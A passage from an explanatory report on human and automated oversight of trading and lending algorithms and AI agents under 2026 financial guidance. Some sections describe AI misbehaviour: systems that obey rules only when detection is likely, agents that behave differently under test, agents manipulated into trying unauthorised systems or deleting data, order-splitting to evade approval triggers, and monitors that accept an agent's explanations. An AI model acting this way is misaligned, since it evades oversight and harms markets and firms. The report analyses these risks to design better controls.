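The people monitoring the algorithm did no better than the trader, whose screen had shown too many warnings to read. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out. That desk mainly watched clients' orders, and did not at first connect the falling market with Citigroup's own trading. A second team saw too few warnings to recognise the scale of the problem, because its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

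Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket from 2013 onward, but the London desk had no such limit. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. Citigroup had also raised the price-move threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion limit eleven days after the incident. This is 69 times the intended order of $58 million, so a trader who entered $3 billion by mistake would again depend on other controls. Citigroup also lowered the hard limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. A tighter limit catches more mistakes but blocks more legitimate trades, so somebody has to set it for each desk and review it as markets change.

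The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings (FCA, 2024). The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor. The firm had also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

### Does human review improve automated decisions?

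Studies of credit or investment advice help show what a human reviewer can contribute, although they don't cover live trading. Lenders have more time than traders to review a computer's recommendation, and researchers can later see which borrowers repaid.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit. The suppliers used a neural network's credit scores and recommended credit limits. From the end of November 2018, about half of them also had a slider to raise or lower each limit if they had information that the model lacked. The others had no slider, though they could still depart from the recommendation to some extent. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in the slider group, and sales orders rose by 68% more.

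The improvement in payments came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. A supplier who has dealt with an obscure customer may know things that no database contains, but that knowledge adds little if the model already has the relevant information.

In the working paper, the slider group's payment results were worse for customers that several suppliers competed for. These suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, an aim the credit model did not include. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the intervention's effects as more pronounced in competitive markets, without mentioning worse payments. The experiment was also short, and it compared more human discretion with less, rather than people with an unaided machine.

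Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender where loan officers see an AI's recommendation, interview the borrower for about half an hour, and then make the final decision. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes raised profit in 52% of cases but on average lowered it by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

Officers contributed more when their notes recorded details such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower faced a lawsuit. They contributed less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also contributed less late on Fridays, when they might want to meet weekly targets, and in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. This reduced most of the harm from connections and targets,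 but fatigue and complicated applications then did more damage.

The lender may have been right to bring people back despite the average loss. It did so partly because the AI was rejecting too many applicants, and the AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved. The lender may have accepted a small loss per loan in order to grow.

Some difficult cases may be better left to an algorithm than to people. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment with car loans, found that algorithmic decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex and risky ones. The experiment did not test human review of the algorithm's decisions.

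### When people add information and when they only approve

An override helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the system in the cases where they disagree. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 loan decisions right, and every mistake costs the same. An officer who overrides eight decisions, six of which the model got wrong, raises the number of correct decisions to 94. An officer who overrides 30 might catch eight of the ten mistakes but reverse 22 correct decisions, which lowers the number to 76.

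This is close to what Arizona State University researcher Tian Lu describes in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the university's interview about a field experiment with loan evaluators. The gains came from a few well-chosen corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. When evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation, their overrides were better but not much more frequent. They were particularly good at correcting recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other.

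Reviewers can also change a recommendation without improving it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a German savings bank to advise on personal loans as investments. After seeing an AI's risk ratings, the bankers departed from its implied advice in 30% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked on it, mostly because they felt more emotional trust. This benefited customers in the experiment, but the same trust would increase their losses if the advice were bad.

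A reviewer may also miss a fault in the system's objective. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the same research, adds that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who did so would be a weak safeguard against a system like Schwab's, in which the firm's revenue helped determine how much cash clients held.

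The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding it does not hurt their careers. A firm could also put a few deliberately wrong orders into a test version of the approval screen and count how many its traders reject.

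The Citigroup trader had the authority to cancel and knew that the intended sale was $58 million, which was information the software did not have. The first check failed because a missing price made the wrong entry look like the right value. At 09:07 the trader compared the expected position with a figure from a separate risk system and saw the problem. A good approval screen would therefore make the trader enter the intended value again and compare it with an independently calculated total, instead of having the trader click "OK".

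### What changes if the strategy is learned

After the Knight incident, investigators could trace the losses to a server, a flag and a function that programmers had moved. A learned strategy has no equivalent line of code to inspect. Engineers can instead run a saved copy on the recorded market data and change one input at a time to see which changes alter its orders. This would rarely give an answer within minutes, and if the system keeps learning, they need a saved copy of the version that was trading.

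Faulty data could also be harder to spot. Programmers can tell ordinary software to reject a share price of −1, but a neural network normally produces an action for any number it receives. Separate software should therefore check inputs before they reach the network.

Restoring an earlier version of a trading network risks the same kind of failure as Knight's. Suppose a network outputs action 3 to wait, and developers later change the order software so that action 3 means "buy immediately". A server with the old network and the new order software will buy when it should wait. A firm can avoid this by installing and restoring the network, its inputs and the order software together.

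Limits on orders and positions work the same way for learned and hand-written strategies, because they do not depend on the reason for a trade. If a client wants 100,000 shares, separate software can block any purchase beyond that number, even if the network outputs another order. Developers should test the system with these limits switched on, since a strategy that never had an order rejected in training might keep resending a rejected one. A cap on the number of messages would limit these repeats.

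Such limits do not catch every harmful strategy. An agent that has learned to spoof, like those in Byrd's simulations, could mislead other traders with orders that are each within the limits. To detect spoofing, a firm has to examine patterns of orders over time, and people are more useful doing that than approving trades one by one.

Cancellation also works before anyone knows what is wrong, so staff should be able to stop a learned system without waiting to find out. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to do this, but a firm can work out a threshold in advance. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $200,000 in missed business and a real fault costs $10 million a minute, which is roughly what Knight lost. If staff need another minute to investigate, they should stop the system first whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2%.

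## Rules on human responsibility: from kill switches to the 2026 guidance on AI agents

EU law requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once, and the UK and the US also have binding rules on the control of live trading systems. These rules cover limits, tests and supervision in some detail but contain very little about what a system should maximise, which is still mostly the firm's decision.

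### What the trading rules require

The most detailed of these rules is RTS 6, an EU regulation on algorithmic trading that has applied since January 2018. A firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also record who made each material change to the software and who approved it. Two Sigma's unrestricted database would have made such a record hard to keep.

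During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm, with alerts that appear within five seconds. Monitoring alone is too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's, so RTS 6 also requires automatic blocks on orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades and keeps it off until a designated employee switches it back on.

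The kill function must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Once a year the firm must assess its algorithms and controls in a report that risk staff write, internal auditors check and senior management approves.

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 when it left the EU. It has been replacing inherited EU rules with its own in stages, so a firm that trades in both places can't assume the two versions will stay the same.

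The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, is much shorter and applies to orders typed by hand as well as those sent by algorithms. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

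In the US, FINRA also requires brokers' employees to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a stock-trading algorithm. Someone who writes the algorithm's reward may therefore have to register, but nobody has to approve the reward.

### Duties that assume somebody understands the algorithm

In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, investigated how several high-frequency trading firms used machine learning. Its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) describes this sample of firms at one point in time. At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

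Most of these components predicted a price from hundreds or thousands of features, and ordinary code then decided what to do. In the simplest version, the code sends a buy order if the model predicts a higher price in one second. A programmer could know every possible action in advance, though not when the algorithm would take it. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, which would have let the system learn the actions as well. RBC's Aiden was already in use by then, but RBC is a broker and was outside the sample.

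The AFM listed the parts of RTS 6 that could be hard to satisfy if nobody can explain an algorithm. The table adds three duties that need less explanation, or none:

| Duty under RTS 6 | What it requires | Does it need an explainable algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill function | Cancel unexecuted orders immediately | No |
| Order limits | Block orders that are too large or too far from the market price | No |
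| Real-time monitoring | Notice unusual trading as it happens | Only to judge whether the trading is legitimate |
| Compliance staff | Have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate | Yes |
| Authority to challenge | Question traders about disorderly trading or suspected abuse | Yes, or staff cannot assess the answer |
| Testing | Ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave "in an unintended manner" | Yes, unless the tests cover every important situation |

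No one can test every situation. If a model had 1,000 features and each could only be high or low, there would be about 10³⁰¹ combinations. The AFM concluded that it might be impossible to know before testing or deployment how such an algorithm will trade.

The firms were not very worried, and argued that supervisors should judge any algorithm by its orders and trades, however it arrived at them. That argument is convincing for a limit on order size but less so for manipulation, since honest traders also cancel most of their orders. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to cause disorder, somebody has to be able to explain whether its behaviour was legitimate.

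Complex models can also be manipulated. If a model uses order book imbalance in ten combinations of features, staff may take longer to notice that somebody is creating false imbalances to influence it.

The AFM also asked when an updated algorithm becomes a new one. The firms regularly updated their models' weights, which can change how an algorithm trades. A firm that updates nightly would need about 250 authorisations a year if every update counted as substantial, and the approver would soon stop reading them. If no update counted, the algorithm could change completely over the year under a single authorisation. A compromise would be to limit how far the algorithm's decisions may drift from those of the approved version.

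The AFM thought that a reinforcement learning system rewarded for profit would probably learn to manipulate the market if other algorithms were vulnerable and manipulation was profitable. It questioned whether existing law was adequate for that risk.

### Credit scoring and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight more explicitly, but for high-risk uses, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not algorithmic trading. Developers must design credit-assessment systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

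The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. Whether the duties already bind lenders in December 2026 depends on that delay.

Even when the duty applies, it guarantees only that somebody can intervene. The loan officers at the Chinese lender in the previous section could intervene, and on average their changes lowered profit.

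The Act comes closest to a rule about the objective where it requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state what the developer designed the system to optimise for. A supervisor could then see, for instance, that a credit model maximises the lender's profit rather than the accuracy of its default forecasts. Borrowers have no general right to see this documentation, and the Act does not prescribe which objective to choose.

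### Rules that affect the objective indirectly

Other rules protect the client's result without mentioning how a system learns. EU and UK best-execution rules require a broker to take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result for its client, taking account of price, cost, speed and the likelihood of completing the order. The broker must also follow the client's specific instructions. A client who picks the arrival price as the benchmark has given an instruction but probably hasn't specified λ, the weight on risk. The broker can then defend a range of values for λ as attempts to get the best result.

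The UK's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A UK service that set its clients' cash share so that an affiliated bank would earn a certain amount, as the SEC alleged Schwab did, would probably struggle to justify that share under the duty. The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have gone further by requiring firms to examine whether their technology took the firm's own interests into account at all.

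EU and UK market abuse law limits what a system may do to pursue its objective. Unlike the US spoofing statute, it does not include intent in its definition of manipulation, which covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A spoofing strategy that a system learned by itself could therefore break the law even though its developer wanted only profit.

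### Hall's proposal to train systems on the rule book

Hall wanted such rules to influence the learned strategy itself. The speech was a thought experiment about future "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out their own strategies. One imaginary agent, Flo, makes money by predicting what other traders will do. If Flo earns most in unstable markets, it may learn to make a fall in prices worse, and this incentive could stay hidden until a real shock.

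Hall's proposed remedy came from Anthropic's 2022 work on training a language model with a "constitution", a set of written principles. The model criticises its own answers against these principles, and training then favours the better answers. A trading system could learn from a regulator's or an exchange's rule book in a similar way.

Written rules are easier to apply to a language model than to a network that turns prices into orders. The network can't process text, so somebody has to translate each rule into a constraint or a penalty, as with a client's mandate. A limit on order size is easy to translate, but a ban on misleading the market needs a detector or some other proxy, and somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

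Hall also wanted stress tests to show how a system reacts to a shock and whether it has a hidden incentive to amplify one, as well as whether the firm would survive. Testers would search for the most damaging inputs, since a network may react very differently to two similar markets, and would repeat the tests as the system learned. The systems would also practise in simulated markets with other learning agents.

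In a hypothetical example, a shock lowers a simulated share price by 5% without the trading system and by 7% with it. The system amplifies the fall, but this does not show that it has an incentive to do so. It may be selling only because it has reached a loss limit, in which case a different limit might solve the problem.

The testers could separate the two explanations by training a copy of the system in a simulator where its own orders don't move the price. The copy should normally sell more than the original, because selling costs it less. If it sells less during the shock, the original was probably selling to push the price down. The test depends on the simulator, because a system can learn to exploit other traders' panic only if the simulated traders panic.

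### Respect for the rules or fear of being caught

Hall recognised that a system might obey the rules only to avoid getting caught. The speech called for tests to rule this out but did not describe one. An example shows why an ordinary test could fail.

Suppose a system can earn $2,000 from each misleading order, and its training imposes a penalty of $100,000 whenever simulated surveillance detects one. On average,

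gain from a breach = $2,000 − chance of detection × $100,000

The system learns to break the rule whenever the chance of detection is below 2%. A second system pays the penalty for every breach, detected or not, so it learns never to break the rule. If surveillance catches 10% of breaches in the test, both systems obey the rule. If it catches only 1% in the real market, the first system would gain an average of $1,000 per breach and may start breaking the rule.

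Testers would therefore have to vary the chance of detection. Lowering it only during the test may reveal nothing, because a system that has stopped learning cannot react to a change it doesn't observe. Testers could instead retrain a copy under weaker surveillance. If breaches return, the good behaviour depended on the detector.

A frozen system may also have learned to avoid only the breaches that the surveillance detects. To find the others, testers need a second detector that was not used in training, or a direct measure of other traders' losses. Byrd's corrected agents, for instance, satisfied the detector used in their training, but other traders still lost heavily.

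Testers of a language-model agent can also state in the prompt that nobody is monitoring the account. ReguSim's results on avoiding detection are mildly reassuring, but a model may behave differently if it can distinguish a test from a real account.

Tests can show that a system still complies when surveillance is weak, which is what matters to other traders, though no set of tests can establish that it values compliance for its own sake.

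### The FSB's guidance on AI agents

RTS 6 was written for firms whose algorithms send orders. An AI agent may also read documents, call other software and move money. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance covering such agents, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB described the 12 practices as a menu rather than an international standard. The final version of 15 October is also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

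The draft said oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It advised firms to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, assign monitoring to staff who had not built the system, and investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

The FSB's list of forms of oversight overlaps with IOSCO's four levels, but the two don't always define terms the same way. The FSB uses "human-on-the-loop" to mean that a person intervenes periodically or when necessary, while IOSCO uses it to mean that the system acts unless a person disapproves. A bank could therefore use the same term with two supervisors and describe different controls.

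The draft suggested that humans approve agents' high-risk actions and any steps outside their original task. It also suggested that two people authorise large transactions, and that firms log each agent's use of tools to check whether it tries to access data it does not need. The insurer DIGIT reports that, in its tests, people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

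The final guidance strengthened the advice on approval. CNA reports that the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and that it advises setting clear, risk-based triggers for approval.

An approval trigger can fail in the same way as a poorly chosen reward. Suppose an agent needs approval for any order above $100,000 and has to buy $180,000 of shares quickly. If approval takes ten minutes, the obvious solution is to place two orders of $90,000. The agent can arrive at this without trying to escape control. Its builder can close the gap by applying the limit to the day's total, and can put the trigger in separate software so that the agent cannot change it.

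The FSB also removed the draft's suggestion to adapt human-resources controls to agents, which treated them as "synthetic employees". The final version instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees had some practical use, because an agent, like a new trader, should have its own identity, limited access and a supervisor. But many controls on employees rely on fear of dismissal or hope of a bonus. Two Sigma could cancel Wu's deferred pay, but it couldn't penalize an agent this way because agents aren't paid. The comparison could also lead a firm to blame a "rogue agent" for a goal that one of its managers had written badly.

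In its new warning, the FSB comes closer to the question of the objective by recognising that a firm can state a goal and get something else. The guidance leaves the choice of goal to the institution. Its first practice, in DIGIT's summary, is to align the use of AI with the organisation's own strategy, risk appetite and objectives. A firm whose objective is to earn more from its clients' cash could fully comply with that practice.

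### What managers have to answer for

The FCA took a similar approach four days after the FSB. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and should seek expert help if they need it.

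Some firms deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to report them or to challenge a decision. Adding controls later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving a new use.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's position is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to an algorithm, a technology vendor or a language model. The publication also covers AI that a manager may not know about because a supplier has embedded it in another product.

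The FCA's evidence came partly from the Mills Review, which its board had commissioned to examine the effect of AI on retail financial services. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response to the review in a speech. In it she also discussed agents in finance and the FCA's own use of AI in supervision.

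Hall's standard for managers seems stricter than "reasonable steps". Suppose a manager approves a complex network based on a simplified explanation that it sells when volatility rises. The network also sells after a rare combination of prices that the explanation omits, and the sale disrupts the market. In Hall's view, the manager is responsible for the difference between the network and a simpler model because the manager chose the network. Under a test of reasonable steps, the manager might have a defence if the firm had searched thoroughly for such surprises, though the firm would still have to answer for the disruption.

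A strict standard makes it less likely that no individual has to answer for a loss. But it could also make managers reject a complex system that is safer on average, because a simple one is easier to defend. Hall thought it less dangerous to use deep learning to discover trading signals and then put them into simpler, more predictable algorithms. The Dutch firms had a partial version of this, in which systems made complex predictions but chose from a short list of hard-coded actions.

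The manager can be held responsible for a model without having any influence over its objective. If a product team sets the reward and an outside company trains the model, the manager may be able to do little except refuse to use it. The approval that RTS 6 requires before release would be a good occasion to write down the objective and the name of whoever chose it, but the rule doesn't require this.

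### Should the guidance become binding?

The industry mainly argues that firms already have controls and should be able to adapt them. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade association of large financial firms, wrote that its members had long used AI in many ways (GFMA (2026)). According to the summary of the response on its website, GFMA praises the draft's focus on outcomes and its acceptance that firms can tailor existing processes, and urges international coordination to avoid regulatory fragmentation.

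There is a good case for this flexibility. A rule requiring human approval of every order would prohibit high-frequency market making without necessarily improving any trade. Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. In the AFM's sample, the learning system predicted a price and fixed code chose the action, a division that does not fit an agent that plans its own steps. Detailed rules could also leave an international bank with several incompatible definitions of the same control. Caution carries risks too. The FSB's final report, as quoted by PYMNTS, warns that firms that don't adopt AI may become less able to detect and manage cyber threats.

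In another response to the draft, MSP Advisory considered the practices comprehensive but not binding enough. The draft described setting performance thresholds in advance as preferable, but acknowledged that this might be harder for agents. MSP Advisory objected that this gives up the principle where it is most needed. By comparison, a trading desk must state its limits before it is allowed to trade.

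This reply is persuasive for permitted actions, prohibited actions and hard limits. Robinhood's separate accounts show that a firm can cap an agent's losses without predicting its behaviour. The reply is less persuasive for the quality of an agent's judgement, because nobody can list in advance every acceptable reading of "manage my savings prudently".

A regulator could therefore require every firm to set such limits in advance while letting each firm choose the numbers. RTS 6 already largely does this. It requires a maximum order value but does not specify one, so it would not have to change whenever the technology did. But a firm can choose a limit too high to help, as Citigroup's London desk arguably did with its $4 billion cap.

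### When there are too many decisions for people to review

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft's advice on oversight as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. If a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each takes three minutes to review carefully, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would probably also become less careful as the day went on.

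The FSB's draft proposes what it calls "AI-in-the-loop", in which software monitors the agents and people respond to its alerts. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce about 109 alerts, which one person could review in five and a half hours.

But only nine of those alerts concern harmful actions, so the reviewer learns that an alert is usually a false alarm. The monitor also misses one harmful action a day, which the reviewer never sees. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through, so whoever sets it is choosing an objective for a second system, the monitor.

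A monitor that resembles the agent may also share its blind spots or accept its explanations, as Claude Fable sometimes did in ReguSim. A bank can reduce this risk by hiding the agent's explanation from the monitor and having people check a random sample of the actions that nobody flagged. Checking 100 a day would take another five hours. If only one unflagged action in about 10,000 is harmful, that sample would catch one about once every 100 days. Sampling can therefore reveal that a monitor has become much worse, but not that it regularly misses a rare, expensive mistake.

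The FSB's draft kept institutions and individuals ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. That is fair only if the accountable person has the power to slow the agents down. If a bank can review 200 actions a day and its agents generate 400 that require approval, the extra 200 should wait, even if the agents then miss some profitable trades.
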